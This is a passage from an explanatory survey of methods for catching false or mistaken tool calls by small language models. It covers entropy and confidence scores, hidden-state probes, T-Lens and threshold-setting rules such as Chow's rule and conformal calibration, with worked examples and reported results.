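In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, a user asked about French history and the value of Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss*. Qwen2.5-7B added "year=1882" to the call that looks up the sculpture's value. All of the samples repeated the mistake and differed only in details such as the type of quotation mark, while the token "year" had a visibly lower probability than its neighbours. (Ordinary validation would also catch this mistake, because the function has no such parameter.)

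Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5, which makes unlikely tokens more common, improved semantic entropy by 0.03 to 0.04 on solvable tasks but by at most 0.01 when false calls were included. In the latter case, taking 30 samples instead of ten added about 0.02. The original method for grouping samples, in which a language model judges whether one text implies another, worked poorly for calls. For Qwen2.5-7B it gave an AUROC of 0.60, against 0.75 for comparing the text directly.

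Sampling is also slow on a phone. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee measured nine seconds for a first pass. At that speed, ten extra calls would add a minute and a half, though software that reuses its work on the prompt could shorten this. The conclusion applies only to entropy scores in single exchanges, since the researchers didn't test conversations with several turns or other ways of comparing samples.

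### Calls that are certain and still false

All the scores except P(True) measure how uncertain the model is about what to write. Sometimes it is uncertain because the tool doesn't fit the request. One BFCL prompt asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres, but the only function computes body mass index from weight and height. A false call must include a weight, and the model is likely to be less certain about a value that the request never gave.

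The refund request, "Get my 40 euros back from the shoe shop", leaves no such gap when the only tool sends money. It supplies both an amount and a recipient, so the tokens after the call marker have probabilities close to 1. If the call marker has a probability of 0.95, the G-NLL is about 0.05. A good call for "Text Ana that I'm late" can have a higher G-NLL because the message could equally well be "I'm late" or "I'm running late". If each wording has a probability of 0.5, the G-NLL is 0.69, so any threshold that blocks the false transfer also blocks the text message.

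Structural alignment bias can produce this case in practice. Liu and colleagues found that models made the most false calls when the request's details matched the tool's parameters, and a complete match also leaves the model little uncertainty about which arguments to fill in. BFCL's irrelevance category mixes near-miss tools with obviously unrelated ones, and Ye and colleagues didn't report separate results for each. The AUROC of 0.81 could therefore overstate how well the score would work in an app where most out-of-scope requests resemble ones its tools can handle.

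The call marker is the only token whose probability compares calling a tool with replying in text, because every later token's probability is conditional on the call having started. If the developer's settings force a call, the software rescales the marker's probability to 1, so a gate should use the value from before the rescaling.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tests a margin between the model's scores for complete tool names, which requires scoring every name on the list. On BFCL, this margin distinguished wrong calls from correct ones better than a hidden-state score did for all three models with enough errors to compare. But a large margin only means that one tool scored well above the others, which can happen even when none of them fits.

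Other methods measure uncertainty only after the tool has returned a result. *Tools in the Loop* (Lymperopoulos and Sarathy, 2025) adds the uncertainty of that result to the uncertainty of the final answer. Its practical formula leaves out the uncertainty of the call itself, and because it needs the tool's result, it can't be used to stop a mistaken money transfer before it happens.

### Confidence stated in words

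When token probabilities aren't available, a developer can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but small models do this badly. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school science questions and on TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are based on common misconceptions. The median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 percent for every model on both tests. The larger models were better calibrated only because their accuracy was closer to the confidence that all the models stated.

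The numbers also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters had AUROCs near 0.5, and the best result at any size was about 0.66. Gemma 3 12B had an AUROC of 0.51 even though it answered 89 percent of the science questions correctly.

The gap widens on harder questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each. The models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence number in fewer than 1 percent of its replies on two of the five tests.

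The model seems to contain the information needed for a better confidence score than its verbal one. In Cacioli (2026), *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B's verbal confidence was near maximum on 97.7 percent of trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.554. The entropy of the first answer token had an AUROC of 0.701 on the same questions.

Cacioli then tried to train the model to report its confidence more accurately. For each training question, the target confidence depended on how many of ten sampled answers were correct, so a question that the model always got wrong had a target of 5 percent. The planned experiment kept only questions that the model usually got right, which left almost no low-confidence examples, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. An unplanned second attempt used all 2,000 questions and reached 0.774, but the model's accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage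 points and it almost always stated either 5 or 95 percent.

These tests concern answers to questions, but Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) come closer to function calling in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, which measures a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's confidence in its final answer after using a tool. On wrong answers to Natural Questions, the model's average confidence was 88 percent without a tool, 90 percent with a search tool and 95 percent after training to use search. On maths problems, a Python interpreter instead lowered confidence in wrong answers, from 97 to 89 percent in the trained model on one test. Xuan and colleagues suggest that noisy search results make the model overconfident, while running code gives definite feedback. Both kinds of feedback come only after the tool has run, so they can't be used to reject the call that produced them.

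In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence was not consistently more useful than a count of the steps taken so far. They also point out that accurate confidence in each step isn't enough to work out the chance that a whole task succeeds. If each of ten calls is 95 percent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is 60 percent when errors are independent, but 95 percent when they always occur together.

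### Whether models act on their own confidence

A separate gate would be less necessary if models abstained on their own when unsure, and there is good evidence that some large ones do. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured models' confidence on multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. GPT-4o tended to abstain when its earlier confidence was below about 77 percent. To test whether confidence affects abstention, they shifted the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separates confident from unconfident trials. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5 percent with the strongest shift towards low confidence to 7.0 percent with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

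Abstaining when unsure doesn't reliably prevent wrong answers. GPT-4o abstained on 57 percent of the questions, but its accuracy on those it answered rose only from 63.7 to 69.1 percent.

In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, four models answered a question, rated their confidence and later chose whether to give the answer to a user or withdraw it. Their ratings predicted that choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Ratings on a verbal scale predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. If the same holds for function calls, asking a model how sure it is of a call mostly shows whether it would make the call again.

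*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* reaches a more negative conclusion about whether models use their confidence at all. In it, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer cost λ points. With confidence c, answering is worthwhile when

c − (1 − c) × λ ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

For a penalty of 10, this means answering only when at least 91 percent confident. Even at a penalty of 100, the models still answered almost everything. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

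The two findings are compatible because a model's confidence can influence whether it abstains without the model becoming more cautious as the penalty for mistakes rises. The instructions also differed. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues either told the models to abstain if no answer was clearly correct or gave them a confidence threshold, and even then Gemma 3 27B rarely abstained until they reworded the threshold prompt. Wang and colleagues gave only the penalty and left the models to work out a threshold. None of these experiments involved function calls, and the smallest model with evidence of acting on its confidence has 27 billion parameters, so a phone-sized model may not do so.

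Ordinary code can apply the rule instead. All ten models that Wang and colleagues tested scored better on a very hard exam with high penalties for wrong answers when code used each model's stated confidence to decide whether its answer should count. Gemma 3n E4B, a model built for phones, improved from −0.86 to −0.30 on a penalty-adjusted scale. Abstaining on every question would have scored 0, so its stated confidence was still too high for the rule to make answering worthwhile.

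## Reading a bad call from the model's hidden states

A language model computes its token probabilities from hidden states, the vectors it produces at each layer for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Hidden states may contain signs of a mismatch between request and tool that don't show in the output. For example, given the amount and recipient in the refund request, the model assigns high probability to the call it writes, but its hidden states may still reflect that the transfer tool moves money in the wrong direction.

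### What a probe is

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state z by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

P(bad call) = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with weights 2 and −1 and b = −1. A call with the state (1.5, 0.2) gets a total of 1.8 and a probability of 0.86. A call with the state (0.3, 0.8) gets a total of −1.2 and a probability of 0.23.

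To train a probe, a developer runs the model on many requests, saves a hidden state for each call, labels each call good or bad, and fits the probe's weights to predict the labels from the hidden states. The model's weights don't change. Li and colleagues' oracle for image features was a probe of this kind. The training set must contain both good and bad calls, and each model needs its own probe, because the numbers in one model's hidden states don't correspond to those in another's. A trained probe adds almost nothing to the running time, since the model has already computed the hidden state the probe uses.

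The labels determine what a probe detects. If all the bad calls in the training set have wrong arguments, the probe may miss a well-formed call to a tool that doesn't fit the request.

### Probes for wrong calls

In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small neural networks, for three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They took about 2,400 requests from Glaive, a public dataset of function-calling conversations, and had each model write its own call. They labelled the call bad if its function name or arguments differed from the reference. The probes used the final layer's hidden states at the function name, the arguments and the closing bracket.

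For comparison, they also had the model write the call three times and checked whether the versions agreed.

| Model | Bad calls caught by the probe | Share of the probe's alarms that were right | Bad calls caught by repeating the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 86% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 71% | 73% |
| Qwen 7B | 62% | 34% | 45% |

Repeating the call caught more bad calls than the probe on two of the three models and raised almost no false alarms. Healy and colleagues report higher recall for the probe on all three, but their figure for it averages recall over good and bad calls. On Qwen 7B, approving every call would have been right 83 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the probe. The probe's advantage is that it needs no extra runs of the model.

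In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) got better results with simple linear probes. They ran 18 models on 750 BFCL requests each and saved the hidden state of each call's last token at every fifth layer. For most models, the probes had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers. Perplexity, which ranks calls by their average token probability, had a mean AUROC of 0.62 for models with about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for those with 70 billion. The probes worked best in the middle and later layers, so the final layer that Healy and colleagues used may not be the best choice.

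The probes also detected some kinds of error absent from their training data, with an AUROC above 0.75 for many models. They transferred less well between datasets, reaching only about 0.70 to 0.75 when trained to detect wrong argument values on Glaive and tested on BFCL, or the reverse.

An AUROC above 0.80 can still mean many false alarms. To catch 90 percent of the wrong calls, the probes on the 8-billion-parameter models had to flag 50 to 60 percent of the good ones. The study also provides little evidence about false calls, because every request had a function that could serve it. It provides little evidence about small models because Yeats and colleagues left Gemma 3 1B and Phi-4-mini out of the probe analysis for making too many mistakes.

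### Model size and the choice of detector

*Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* (Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026, with co-authors at Amazon) included small models. It compared a version of Healy and colleagues' probe, extended to eight layers, with detectors that use only attention weights. The attention detectors treat tokens as points in a network and attention weights as the links between them, then measure how well connected the network is at each layer. One version gives the measurements for every layer to a classifier, and another first summarises how they change across layers. All of them train on labelled calls from Glaive. The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong calls from correct ones.

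| Model | Hidden-state probe | Attention, every layer | Attention, summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.856 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.967 | 0.918 | 0.894 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.896 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.905 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 0.969 | 0.924 | 0.432 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.848 | 0.870 | 0.888 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.882 | 0.917 | 0.907 |

Noël and colleagues recommend choosing a detector by model size, with the every-layer attention version for models up to 3 billion parameters and from 14 billion upward, and the summarised version at 8 billion. The evidence for these boundaries is weak, because the test sets had roughly 110 to 150 calls, and on Llama 3.2 3B the two best detectors differ by 0.010 while the 95 percent interval for each is more than 0.06 wide. For models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, the table supports simply using the hidden-state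 probe, which was either the best detector or within 0.010 of the best.

A second experiment used only Llama models and limited every detector to eight layers. At 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the hidden-state probe scored 0.89, 0.92 and 0.92, while the every-layer attention detector scored 0.57, 0.67 and 0.84. Attention detectors therefore seem to gain more from model size. Combining hidden-state and attention signals improved on the better of the two by at most 0.004.

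The summarised version did worse than chance on Phi-4-mini. Noël and colleagues blame grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share part of their computation. But they say their Llama models use it too, and the same detector worked on those, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Probes for false calls and for needing a tool

Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, trained probes specifically on false calls. The probes use neurons at the last token of the prompt as input, so they can flag a request before the model writes anything. Each neuron is a unit within a layer that adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how active the unit is.

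The researchers collected requests that no offered tool could serve, sampled eight responses to each, and kept the requests on which the model either called a tool every time or never did. The probes separated these two groups with an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.99 for Qwen3-4B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 4B. Between 2 and 16 neurons were enough. However, random sets of neurons as large as the full set the researchers had chosen worked almost as well, so the same information must be present in many neurons.

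These scores overstate how well the probes would work as a gate. Leaving out requests with mixed outcomes removes the hardest cases. More importantly, the test compares false calls with correct declines, whereas a gate has to separate false calls from good calls. A score that measured only how inclined the model was to call a tool would do very well on this test but would also flag every good call. Ordinary validation would also catch many of the false calls, since Qwen3-4B made a call on 53 percent of the test requests that came with no tools but on 1 percent of those with one unsuitable tool.

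Ke and colleagues also used the probe to decide when to shift the model's activity away from calling a tool. They added a second probe to encourage calls that the model was about to miss. Qwen3-4B's false calls fell from 27.1 to 3.4 percent, and its correct calls on 45 requests that needed one rose from 75.6 to 91.1 percent. The rise in correct calls suggests that the first probe didn't flag many good calls, although 45 requests is a small test.

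Other probes predict whether the model needs a tool. *To Call or Not to Call*, by Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), labels a request as needing a tool if the model can't answer it well enough without one. When allowed to choose, Llama 3.2 3B searched the web for every question in one test. Its score was 0.67 when a probe picked which 40 percent of the questions to search for, and 0.64 when it searched for the first 40 percent. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 for a similar probe across six models. Using that probe cut tool calls by 38 percent with little loss of accuracy.

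A probe for need can't detect a false call, because need doesn't depend on which tools are offered. "Will it rain in London tomorrow?" requires outside help whether the model is offered a weather service or a timer, so the probe would favour a call in both cases. Wu and colleagues also tried to predict whether a particular tool would improve the answer and found only small, inconsistent gains, even when they gave the model a description of the tool.

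### T-Lens: directions made from words

All of these probes need labelled calls. *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector from the meanings of words, without labelled false calls. The detector uses the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026 to connect hidden states with words in the model's vocabulary.

At the final layer, a token's logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. The lens computes the corresponding weights for an earlier layer using the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final hidden state changes when a number in the earlier one changes slightly, averaged over many prompts. Suppose the logit of "irrelevant" is the first number in the final state plus twice the second. If raising a number in a middle layer by 1 raises the first by 0.5 and the second by 1, it raises the logit by 0.5 + 2 × 1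 = 2.5. Repeating this for every number in the middle layer gives a list of weights, which is the word's direction at that layer.

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) used the lens to build directions for four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each kind, they averaged the directions of words that express it, then subtracted the average for words that express certainty to remove what the two groups have in common. Shifting a model's hidden states along these directions made it hesitate even on simple questions.

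T-Lens adds a direction for poor tool fit. The preparation takes four steps, once for each model:

1. Average the directions of six words (irrelevant, unrelated, unsupported, unavailable, inappropriate, mismatch) and subtract the average for their opposites (relevant, related and so on). The result is the seed direction.
2. Project the seed direction onto Braun and colleagues' four directions. This gives its uncertainty part.
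3. Take 429 pairs of opposite adjectives from WordNet, a database of English words, and remove the uncertainty part from each pair's direction. Choose the ten pairs that best reconstruct the rest of the seed direction. What they reconstruct is the applicability part.
4. Discard what remains, which mostly reflects the particular seed words.

On average, the uncertainty part makes up 33 percent of the seed direction's squared length, the applicability part 42 percent and the discarded remainder 25 percent. The pairs chosen most often include necessary/unnecessary and compatible/incompatible.

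When the model proposes a call, T-Lens computes

score = z(uncertainty) + z(applicability) + z(entropy)

The first two terms measure how closely the hidden state just before the answer points along each part of the seed direction. Despite its name, the applicability term rises as the tool fits less well. The third term is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over its written reasoning, or over the answer if there is no reasoning. The function z puts the terms on the same scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, both measured on a set of good calls. The terms have equal weights because choosing better weights would require labelled false calls. T-Lens withholds a call if its score is above a threshold that about 5 percent of those good calls exceed.

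The BFCL triangle prompt shows how the sum works. Gemma 3 4B was asked for the triangle's area but offered only a body-mass-index calculator. It called the calculator and passed the triangle's height as a person's. Compared with good calls, this call was at the 89th percentile for entropy, the 69th for uncertainty and the 95th for applicability. On a bell curve, those percentiles are about 1.23, 0.50 and 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, which add up to 3.37. Neither entropy nor uncertainty alone would have stopped the call, but the actual total was just above the threshold.

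### How many false calls T-Lens stops

Malagnino and colleagues tested nine models on BFCL in 14 configurations, because some models ran with two call formats. They then tested the same directions on adapted versions of RelyToolBench and MetaTool, using six of the models. The table shows the average share of false calls that each method stopped when its threshold blocked exactly 5 percent of good calls.

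| Method | BFCL | RelyToolBench | MetaTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Lens | 52% | 55% | 17% |
| P(True), which needs an extra run | 37% | 19% | 35% |
| Entropy | 35% | 15% | 7% |
| G-NLL | 21% | 9% | 11% |
| Trained probe | 56% | not reported | not reported |

The trained probe learned from labelled false and good calls and missed 44 percent of the false ones. That miss rate is a more realistic guide to how well a probe would work as a gate than Ke and colleagues' near-perfect scores. T-Lens came within four points of the trained probe without seeing a labelled false call.

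G-NLL did badly here, although it was the best score in Ye and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that eight of the 14 configurations wrote out their reasoning before the call. A model may resolve its uncertainty while reasoning and then assign the call a high probability. In those cases, entropy covers the reasoning, but G-NLL covers only the call.

The 55 percent result on RelyToolBench is less solid than it looks, because five of the six models made only 6 to 11 false calls each on the 203 out-of-scope requests. T-Lens's lead comes mostly from Llama 3.1 8B, which made 68 false calls, of which T-Lens stopped 76.5 percent. On MetaTool, where the model chooses among ten plugins, P(True) stopped twice as many false calls as T-Lens. Malagnino and colleagues suggest that asking directly about the chosen plugin suits this task better. T-Lens stopped slightly more false calls when it used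 only its two hidden-state terms, without entropy (58 percent on RelyToolBench and 19 percent on MetaTool).

All six models in these transfer tests had at least 8 billion parameters, so the evidence on small models comes only from BFCL. The next table gives those results. The thresholds were set in advance on separate calls, so the share of good calls blocked varies. The entropy column is calculated from the differences reported in the paper.

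| Configuration | False calls stopped by T-Lens | False calls stopped by entropy | Good calls blocked by T-Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 33.8% | 33.8% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompt mode | 54.5% | 42.6% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, function-calling mode | 54.0% | 57.2% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.2% | 32.1% | 10.9% |

T-Lens beat entropy by about 8 percentage points on average in these four configurations and by about 18 in the ten with larger models. It showed no gain for Gemma 3 1B, and its result for Qwen3-1.7B depended on the call format. The largest gain was for Gemma 3 4B, but T-Lens also blocked more than twice the intended share of good calls there, so part of the gain may be due to an overly strict threshold. On a phone-sized model, entropy alone might do about as well, and it doesn't need hidden states.

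### Poor fit or general negativity

Malagnino and colleagues tested whether the choice of seed words mattered by rebuilding T-Lens from other words and changing nothing else. At the same kind of preset threshold, T-Lens stopped 56.4 percent of false calls with the original words and an average of 33.6 percent with random words related to tool tasks. With negated adjectives unrelated to tools, such as "unhappy" against "happy", it still stopped 53.8 percent, and five of the 50 sets of such adjectives did at least as well as the original words.

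The signal in the hidden state therefore seems to be largely a general negative evaluation, as Malagnino and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the adjective pairs that define the applicability part, such as eligible/ineligible, are a word and its negation. The name "applicability" is more specific than the control supports. In Qwen3-32B, the words closest to the applicability part included "uglify" and "semicolon".

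Another experiment does connect the signal with tool fit. Malagnino and colleagues tested four models by replacing the right tool with one from the same domain that couldn't serve the request, keeping the parameters the same. Swaps of this kind cause many false calls in SABEval. The applicability term rose by 1.5 to 5.9 standard deviations, more than the uncertainty term did. Renaming and rewording the right tool moved either term by at most 0.3. Making an argument ambiguous mainly raised the uncertainty term.

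The two findings are compatible, because a general negative signal could rise when a tool doesn't fit. To show that the applicability part is more specific than that, researchers would have to repeat the tool swap with a direction built from "unhappy" and "happy" and find a smaller rise. Malagnino and colleagues don't report this test.

The exact meaning of the signal hardly matters for deciding whether to withhold a call. It matters more if the app tells the user why, because a message that no tool fits could appear when something else about the request is wrong. Of the calls T-Lens withheld at least partly for applicability, 76 percent were false, compared with 68 percent of all withheld calls. The labels are therefore somewhat informative, but the user needed about a quarter of the calls withheld for this reason.

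### A trainable filter with a penalty for wrong calls

Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, published in July, tested a filter on three small models: Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. They also proposed a measure that penalises wrong calls:

IDK Score = (correct − incorrect) / total

Wang and colleagues' scoring rule, with a penalty of 1, gives one point for a right call, minus one for a wrong call and zero for a withheld call, then averages over all requests. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 requests right, for a score of 0.40. A filter that withholds 20 of the wrong calls and 5 of the right ones leaves 65 right and 10 wrong, which raises the score to 0.55 even though fewer requests succeed. Under this rule, making a call raises the expected score if the call is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Broecker and colleagues say developers can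 change the penalty to suit their application.

Their filter has the model answer each request two to five times and measures how much the answers vary. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then decides whether to withhold the call. The forest can use the variation in the text alone, or add token probabilities and the variation in the final hidden states. The training data came from GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote new questions for existing BFCL functions and calls. The table shows IDK Scores for Llama 3.2 3B.

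| Test | No filter | Text | Text and token probabilities | Text, probabilities and hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL irrelevance | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.217 | 0.229 |
| BFCL, one Python function | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.738 | 0.743 |
| BFCL, several functions | 0.700 | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.760 |
| APIGen, 10,000 generated tasks | 0.342 | 0.453 | 0.532 | 0.541 |

The irrelevance result is encouraging because the filter was trained only on requests that a function could serve. If every answer counted as either right or wrong, the unfiltered score of 0.025 means that about 49 percent were false calls, and a perfect filter would have scored 0.51. The filter achieved somewhat less than half of that possible improvement. Nearly all of the gain came from token probabilities, and hidden states added only 0.012. Hidden states may still contain a lot of information about tool fit, because the filter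 measures only how much they vary between answers.

Like semantic entropy, the filter can't catch a mistake that the model repeats every time. In one example, the model was asked to average a list of decimal numbers and wrote a call for a list of whole numbers in all five attempts. The filter can also withhold a good call because of harmless differences in wording, such as when the model writes the same formula as "3x^2" in one attempt and "3*x^2" in another.

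### Access to the model's activations

The text version of this filter works with any model, and entropy and G-NLL need only token probabilities. Probes, attention detectors and T-Lens all need the model's internal activations, which companies generally don't provide through their APIs. A developer who runs an open model has access to them in principle, but the software that runs the model may not expose them. At the time of Yeats and colleagues' study, vLLM returned hidden states only from the last layer, so they ran every finished call through a second program to get the others. On a phone, this would require another pass through the model for each call.

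An app therefore needs software that returns the hidden state of a chosen layer while the model runs. T-Lens also needs the model's Jacobian, which is public for some models. For others, developers can estimate it from ordinary unlabelled prompts. The remaining computation is small. Ke and colleagues' detector for Qwen3-4B added about 1.6 milliseconds per request to the model's normal pass.

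## Setting the threshold and handling a withheld call

The developer has to choose the score threshold at which the gate withholds a call and decide what the app does next. Both choices depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a gate estimates the probability p that the tool in a proposed call fits the request. Let c_w be the cost of a false call and c_b the cost of blocking a good one. Running the call has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w, and withholding it has an expected cost of p × c_b. Running it is cheaper when

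(1 − p) × c_w < p × c_b

Adding p × c_w to both sides gives c_w < p × (c_w + c_b), so the app should run the call only if

p > c_w / (c_w + c_b)

This is Chow's rule, an idea C. K. Chow published in 1957 for machines that read printed characters and could reject unclear ones. The penalty rule that Wang and colleagues gave to language models, c ≥ λ / (1 + λ), is the same rule with c_w = λ and c_b = 1.

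The threshold depends only on the ratio between the penalty for a wrong call and the penalty for withholding a right one, and this ratio differs greatly between tools. Suppose a pointless weather lookup has a penalty of 1 and failing to look up the weather when someone asks has a penalty of 4. The threshold is then 0.2, so the app should run the lookup even if the probability p that it fits the request is only 0.25. A false payment might have a penalty of 99, while blocking a good one has a penalty of 1 because the user can still approve it, so the threshold is 0.99. If p is 0.9 for both calls, the app should run the lookup and withhold the payment.

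*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule on tool calls at three levels of risk. A correct call earned 1 point, a withheld call earned 0, and a wrong call lost 1/9, 1 or 9 points, which gives thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The table shows the average points per request for Llama 3.2 3B; withholding every call would score 0.

| Source of the probability | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
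|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the call's token probabilities | 0.231 | −0.209 | −1.528 |
| The same product, recalibrated | 0.233 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MICE | 0.237 | 0.071 | 0.013 |

At low risk, the source of the probability hardly mattered, because running almost every call was close to the best policy. At high risk, the raw token probabilities were so overconfident that the gate did far worse than withholding every call. Recalibration raised the scores to exactly zero, which suggests that the gate then withheld nearly every call. MICE, a classifier that also uses how the output develops across the model's layers, separated right calls from wrong ones well enough to score slightly above zero. Every request in this test needed a tool, so the bad calls had the wrong tool or wrong arguments. The results may not carry over to calls made when no tool should answer.

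### What recalibration changes

Chow's rule compares p with a fixed number, so it works only if p is calibrated. If calls assigned a probability of 0.95 fit only 70 percent of the time, a threshold of 0.9 will let through payments that the rule should stop.

Platt scaling corrects the probabilities by fitting p = σ(a × score + b) to labelled calls. Temperature scaling of the score fits only a. Both change which calls clear a threshold of 0.9 but keep the calls in the same ranking.

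*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with Qwen3-14B on trivia questions from TriviaQA. A filter released the model's answer only if its estimated probability of being right exceeded a threshold τ, set to 0.65 or 0.85. A right answer earned 1 − τ points, a wrong one lost τ and no answer earned 0, so Chow's rule sets the threshold at τ. The probability came from P(True), the model's own judgment of whether its answer was right. With raw probabilities, the filter released answers to 71 percent of the questions, and 36 percent of those answers were wrong, for an average loss of 0.075 points per question. After logistic calibration on 500 other questions, it released answers to 20 percent, and 23 percent of those were wrong, for an average gain of 0.024 points. Calibration left the AUROC unchanged at 0.779.

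Some forms of recalibration do change the order, as Ye and colleagues point out. Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed accuracy of similar scores, so a high score can end up below a lower one. Applying a temperature to each token before adding up the log-probabilities can also reorder calls of different lengths. Suppose there are two options at each step, and one call has a single doubtful token with a probability of 0.5, while another has five tokens at 0.88. Their G-NLLs are 0.69 and 0.64. A temperature of 2 leaves the 0.5 unchanged but lowers each 0.88 to 0.73, so the first call's G-NLL stays at 0.69 while the longer call's rises to 1.57.

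The labelled calls must also contain false calls in roughly the same proportion as in real traffic. If a score is equally common among good and false calls, a call with that score has a 50 percent chance of being good in a calibration set with equal numbers of each. In real traffic with 900 good calls for every 40 false ones, the chance is 900/940, or 96 percent.

### A threshold set from good calls

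False calls can be hard to collect, particularly for a new app. Split conformal calibration sets the threshold from good calls alone, for a chosen share α of good calls that the developer is willing to block:

1. Collect n calls that the requests really needed and score them, with higher scores meaning more suspicion.
2. Multiply n by α and round down to get k.
3. Use the (k + 1)th highest score as the threshold and withhold any new call that scores above it.

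With 300 calls and a 5 percent target, k is 15 and the threshold is the 16th highest score. If a new good call comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 301 scores. It can exceed the threshold only if it ranks in the top 16, so the chance of blocking the call is at most 16/301, or 5.3 percent.

The guarantee is an average over all the sets of 300 calls the developer might have collected. For any one set, the true blocking rate typically differs from 5.3 percent by a point or so. The proof also requires the calls to be exchangeable, meaning that the new call could equally well have been any of the 301. Malagnino and colleagues calibrated T-Lens, their hidden-state detector, and its rivals in this way on BFCL, with 209 to 383 good calls per configuration. The bound averaged 5.15 percent, but T-Lens blocked 6.3 percent of good calls, and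 entropy, one of the rivals, blocked 7.5 percent. The calibration and test requests came from separate groups, so they were only approximately exchangeable. T-Lens also used the same calibration calls to scale its scores, so its bound would be approximate even if the requests were fully exchangeable.

The method doesn't limit how many false calls the gate misses. A gate that gave every call a random score would satisfy the 5.3 percent bound and still let through about 95 percent of false calls. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) aims instead to control the error rate among accepted outputs. That rate depends on how common errors are and how many the gate stops, so a developer can't work it out from good calls alone.

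### A day of traffic

Suppose an app's model makes 900 needed calls and 40 false ones in a day. The gate stops 52 percent of the false calls and blocks 5 percent of the needed ones, which is the average result for T-Lens on BFCL.

| | Good calls | False calls |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 900 | 40 |
| Withheld | 45 | about 21 |
| Run | 855 | about 19 |

The gate blocks 45 good calls to stop about 21 false ones, so it is worth using only if a false call is a little over twice as harmful as a blocked good one. This is probably the case for payments but probably not for weather lookups. If the model made only 10 false calls a day, the gate would stop about 5, and a false call would have to be almost nine times as harmful as a blocked good one for the gate to be worth using.

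About two thirds of the calls withheld on this day are good. In Malagnino and colleagues' BFCL tests, about two thirds of the withheld calls were false, because false calls made up 21 percent of all calls there, compared with 4 percent on this day.

A useful gate can still have the wrong threshold. To find the best one, the developer has to compare how many more false calls and how many more good calls each change would block. On BFCL, Malagnino and colleagues found that lowering the threshold blocked more additional false calls than good ones only until the gate was blocking about 4 percent of good calls. If both mistakes are equally bad, blocking more than 4 to 5 percent of good calls would do more harm than good. In traffic with fewer false calls, that limit would be lower.

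### Thresholds that drift

These calculations all assume that the gate will still block about 5 percent of good calls once the app is in use. Malagnino and colleagues tested this assumption by setting thresholds on BFCL's expert-written prompts and applying them unchanged to its live user prompts.

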